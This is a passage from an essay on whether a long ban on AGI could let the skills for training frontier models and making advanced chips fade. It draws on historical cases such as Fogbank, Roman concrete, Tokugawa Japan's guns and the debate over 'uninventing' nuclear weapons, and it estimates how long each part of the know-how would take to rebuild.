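The record of modern cases makes a pause of a few decades more plausible, especially one that scientists and the public supported and that began before any company had built AGI. It is almost no guide to what would happen over several centuries, because none of the cases is old enough.

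## Whether the know-how could be lost

A ban on AGI that lasted several generations might become easier to keep, because the people who knew how to build advanced AI would have died. Nobody has built AGI, so the know-how that could be lost is how to build frontier models. If it were lost, anyone who later wanted AGI would have to recover it first.

A society can lose a technology in four ways. Its documents can perish. Its tacit skill, which people learn by practice and never fully write down, can die with the people who have it. The industry that supplies materials and equipment can close. Or people can stop wanting the technology. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses a similar division to ask when disarmament would be hard to reverse. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people stop making something but keep the skills and institutions, and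 strong decline, in which these have fallen apart. Weak decline can be straightforward to reverse, but strong decline is very hard to undo. A ban on AGI would at first cause weak decline, which might take decades to become strong.

### Greek fire and Roman concrete

From the late seventh century, the Byzantine navy attacked ships with Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water. The emperors let only a few people know how to make and use it, which made the knowledge easier to lose, and at some point it stopped being passed on. Historians think the main ingredient was crude petroleum, but they have no reliable recipe.

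The Roman architect Vitruvius described the mixture of lime and volcanic ash used in concrete in the first century BC, and his book survived. But after the western empire fell, Europeans mostly stopped building with concrete on a large scale, because they no longer had the trained builders, the supply of ash or a state that paid for harbours and domes. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton worked out which kinds of lime harden under water, and manufacturers developed modern cement in the 19th century.

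These losses lasted for centuries, but they are weak evidence against conditional inevitability. The Roman loss followed a political collapse, which the claim excludes. In both cases, later engineers also found substitutes for the original recipe. Modern armies have other incendiary weapons, and builders have Portland cement.

### Fogbank and the Saturn V

Rich modern states with large archives can lose skills too. *Nuclear Weapons* (GAO, 2009) describes how US officials forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. Factories produced Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. When the government began to refurbish the warheads in 2000, it had only a small pilot plant and few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

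Officials planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and allow two years for relearning how to make Fogbank. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 they found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. In 2000 officials had considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but they dropped the idea partly because they were confident that they could make Fogbank again.

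Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a 2009 Los Alamos article that traced the problem to an impurity that was present in the original ingredients but removed by modern purification. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left it out.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff. The audit supports this, as it found that officials stopped funding the pilot plant for a time and that the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the new factory. Fogbank therefore shows that a skill can disappear within about twenty years, but recovering it was less difficult than the cost and delay suggest.

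Better records help only partly. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, the factory that made most of the plutonium cores for American warheads until 1989. A new factory can use these papers, but it still has to train welders.

Some of the know-how for building the engines of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, was also lost. NASA last launched the rocket in 1973 and kept drawings and several complete engines. When its engineers took one apart about forty years later, they found that welders and machinists had adjusted each engine by hand and had not recorded every change. The engineers scanned the parts, made some new ones and successfully fired one component, the gas generator. NASA then chose other engines for its next large rocket. As with concrete, people had other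 ways to do the job, so they did not need to recover the old skill exactly.

### Japan and the gun

The standard example of a society that gave up a technology on purpose is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, popularised it in his book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to a 1979 Kirkus Reviews summary of his account, Europeans brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a decade or two Japanese gunsmiths had improved them, adding, for example, a cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. By 1575 guns had proved superior to swords. But after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived. Perrin thought this should encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons, according to a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation.

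Historians of Japan mostly reject this account. Enomoto reports that Japanese historians have heavily criticised and dismissed it. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes two Western historians who agree with them. Peter Lorge writes that the Japanese did not give up guns, and that peace made the new way of fighting irrelevant. Conrad Totman writes, "Guns went out of style because war ended." Gunnery schools also kept teaching, and in 1778 one master published a design for a cannon on an adjustable carriage.

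Japan therefore lost most of its demand for guns but kept much of the knowledge. Its experience suggests that a society can neglect a powerful weapon for two centuries if it has no enemy to fight. But the demand returned when foreign warships arrived. A ban on AGI that relied on fading interest would have the same weakness, since one new rivalry could revive that interest.

### Whether people could uninvent the bomb

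MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argue that if design stopped and the designers had no successors, the tacit part of their knowledge would die with them. A later government would have textbooks and drawings but would have to repeat much of the original work. In a version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that design might have to stop for about two generations for this to happen.

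Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Physicists had worked out most of the basic physics by early 1943, and most of the remaining work was practical, such as casting explosives without bubbles and making dozens of detonators fire at the same instant.

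MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even programs with up to a million lines of code left out major pieces of physics, and that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual yield was "pretty good". Designers relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. One tried to write this judgement down in a secret textbook and failed. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones.

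The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took. If drawings and physics were enough, countries that had them should have finished much faster than the United States did.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Knowledge from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
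| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little about weapon design |

The Soviet team tried to copy the American bomb but still had to redo the calculations and experiments. The British team also tried to copy it, but changed the design twice and filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. According to American officials, Pakistan took several years to master implosion, the method of squeezing the core with explosives, even after receiving a proven Chinese design. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but had not produced a bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

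This evidence supports the view that tacit skill matters, but it is a poor measure of how much. The development times include making plutonium or enriched uranium, which is often the larger task, and most of the later countries had less money and industry than the United States. An Israeli air raid also set Iraq back. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge most of these problems.

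They also concede that rediscovery would be easier than discovery. Before 1945, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify a huge effort, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. Later programmes could concentrate on one material and one design that they knew worked. A new generation could learn some of the missing skills from nuclear power stations or from makers of armour-piercing explosives. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the sophisticated weapons the interviewees designed.

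Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American test in the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts considered credible. This is evidence against design skill being a strong barrier, but the physicists worked only on paper and never had to machine plutonium or cast explosives.

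The dispute is partly about what "uninvent" means. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?* cites the writer Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world, and Christopher Ford's argument that relearning bomb design after a long absence can be very hard. The two views are compatible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. A slower project is also easier to detect, and their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* notes that American intelligence monitored even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail.

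### What would survive of AI

The written knowledge of AI is very unlikely to be lost the way the recipe for Greek fire was, because universities and individuals all over the world have copies of the main papers and textbooks. The core method is also short enough that a programmer can write a basic transformer and the code to train it in a few hundred lines. Training at a very large scale takes far more software, but much of that is public too.

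Trained weights are a second kind of record, with no equivalent in the history of nuclear weapons. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap hard drive. Drives fail within years or decades, so somebody has to keep copying the weights, but thousands of people already have copies. A government could reduce the number of copies by making possession a crime, but it could hardly be sure of destroying them all.

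The weights preserve more than a design would, because a model can explain how to train models and can write much of the code. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in the 1990s that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle to putting human expertise into machines. Programmers then often had to write the expertise down as rules, whereas language models learn from examples and can pick up some skills that nobody has put into words. Saved models would therefore preserve some of the know-how that would otherwise be lost when engineers die. It is unclear how much, because companies keep their best methods secret and the models that anyone can download may not have been trained on them.

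Anyone who ran a saved model from 2026 would also see that machines can write programs and solve research problems in mathematics. That might be enough to encourage a future government to try to build AGI, even though it could not be sure that the last steps were possible, since nobody has demonstrated AGI as Hiroshima demonstrated the bomb.

### The skill of training large models

Training a frontier model takes practical skill that published methods cover only in part. Engineers have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, notice when a run is going wrong, and decide whether to restart it or change the settings. They also have to guess which ideas from small experiments will still work at large scale. DeepSeek, for example, knew how to train models but failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers present.

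Only a few thousand people do technical work at the leading AI companies, and fewer still have managed the largest training runs. But most of them are young. If the typical engineer is about 30, many will still be working in 2055. Most of the people who made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, were gone within twenty years, but AI engineers could be available for thirty or forty. Without practice, their skills would fade sooner, because the chips and software they knew would disappear and they would forget details.

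Whether the know-how survived a ban would depend largely on the ban's rules. MIRI's draft agreement would let developers train models of up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval, so engineers could keep practising on runs of moderate size and teach their successors. Cloud providers and weather forecasters would also preserve some of the skills by running large computer clusters, much as nuclear power stations preserve some of the skills needed for bombs. The know-how would be likely to die out only if the ban covered nearly all training of general models.

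Rebuilding would probably take a few years. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a model near the frontier by 2025, but it hired experienced people and could buy chips. A group with neither would take longer. New bomb designers needed about five years to become useful, and about five years is a reasonable guess for a new generation of AI engineers working mostly from documents.

### The skill of making advanced chips

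Chipmaking is a better candidate for strong decline, because it depends on tacit skill and on a supply chain with very few companies at each step. ASML took 18 years to go from an EUV prototype to commercial chips, and China has yet to make a chip with its own EUV machine, even with the help of former ASML engineers. If the companies that make the mirrors, light sources and chips all closed, their staff would scatter, and drawings would not replace their skills.

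A ban on AI chips alone would not erase most of the know-how for making them. The factories that make them also make advanced processors for phones and computers, using the same lithography machines. Demand for those processors would sustain the industry and its apprenticeships. Only the skills that mainly serve AI, such as making high-bandwidth memory and some of the packaging, would be at risk. For the rest to disappear, governments would have to stop all advanced chipmaking, which would also deprive people of the many other products that depend on it.

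### How long recovery would take

The table gives rough guesses for each part, based mainly on the cases of Fogbank, the bomb and EUV lithography.

| What could fade | Conditions | Time until most of it is gone | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, code and released weights | A worldwide campaign to destroy copies, or a collapse of civilisation | Probably centuries, if ever | Very little if one good copy survives |
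| Skill in very large training runs | A ban on nearly all training of general models | 30 to 40 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Memory and packaging for AI chips | A ban on AI chips only | 10 to 20 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Leading-edge chipmaking in general | A halt to all advanced chips | 10 to 20 years | 10 to 20 years |
| Demand for AGI | A long peace, or a lasting fear of AGI | Impossible to predict | None, since it can return at once |

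If the know-how took a long time to rebuild, a ban that occasionally lapsed would be more likely to prevent AGI, because developers would need a longer lapse to build it. Suppose that lapses last five years on average, with the same chance of ending at any moment. If developers needed only one year to build AGI, about 82% of lapses would last long enough. If they needed ten years, including nine to recover the skills and factories, only about 14% would.

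This protection is limited because once the skills have gone, they cannot decline any further. The yearly chance of AGI then stays at a lower level unless something else keeps reducing it. It might even rise again, because a civilisation that continued physics and engineering would develop better tools for other purposes, and some of them would make the lost skills easier to recover or unnecessary. Smeaton, for example, worked out how to make hydraulic mortar without a Roman builder to teach him.
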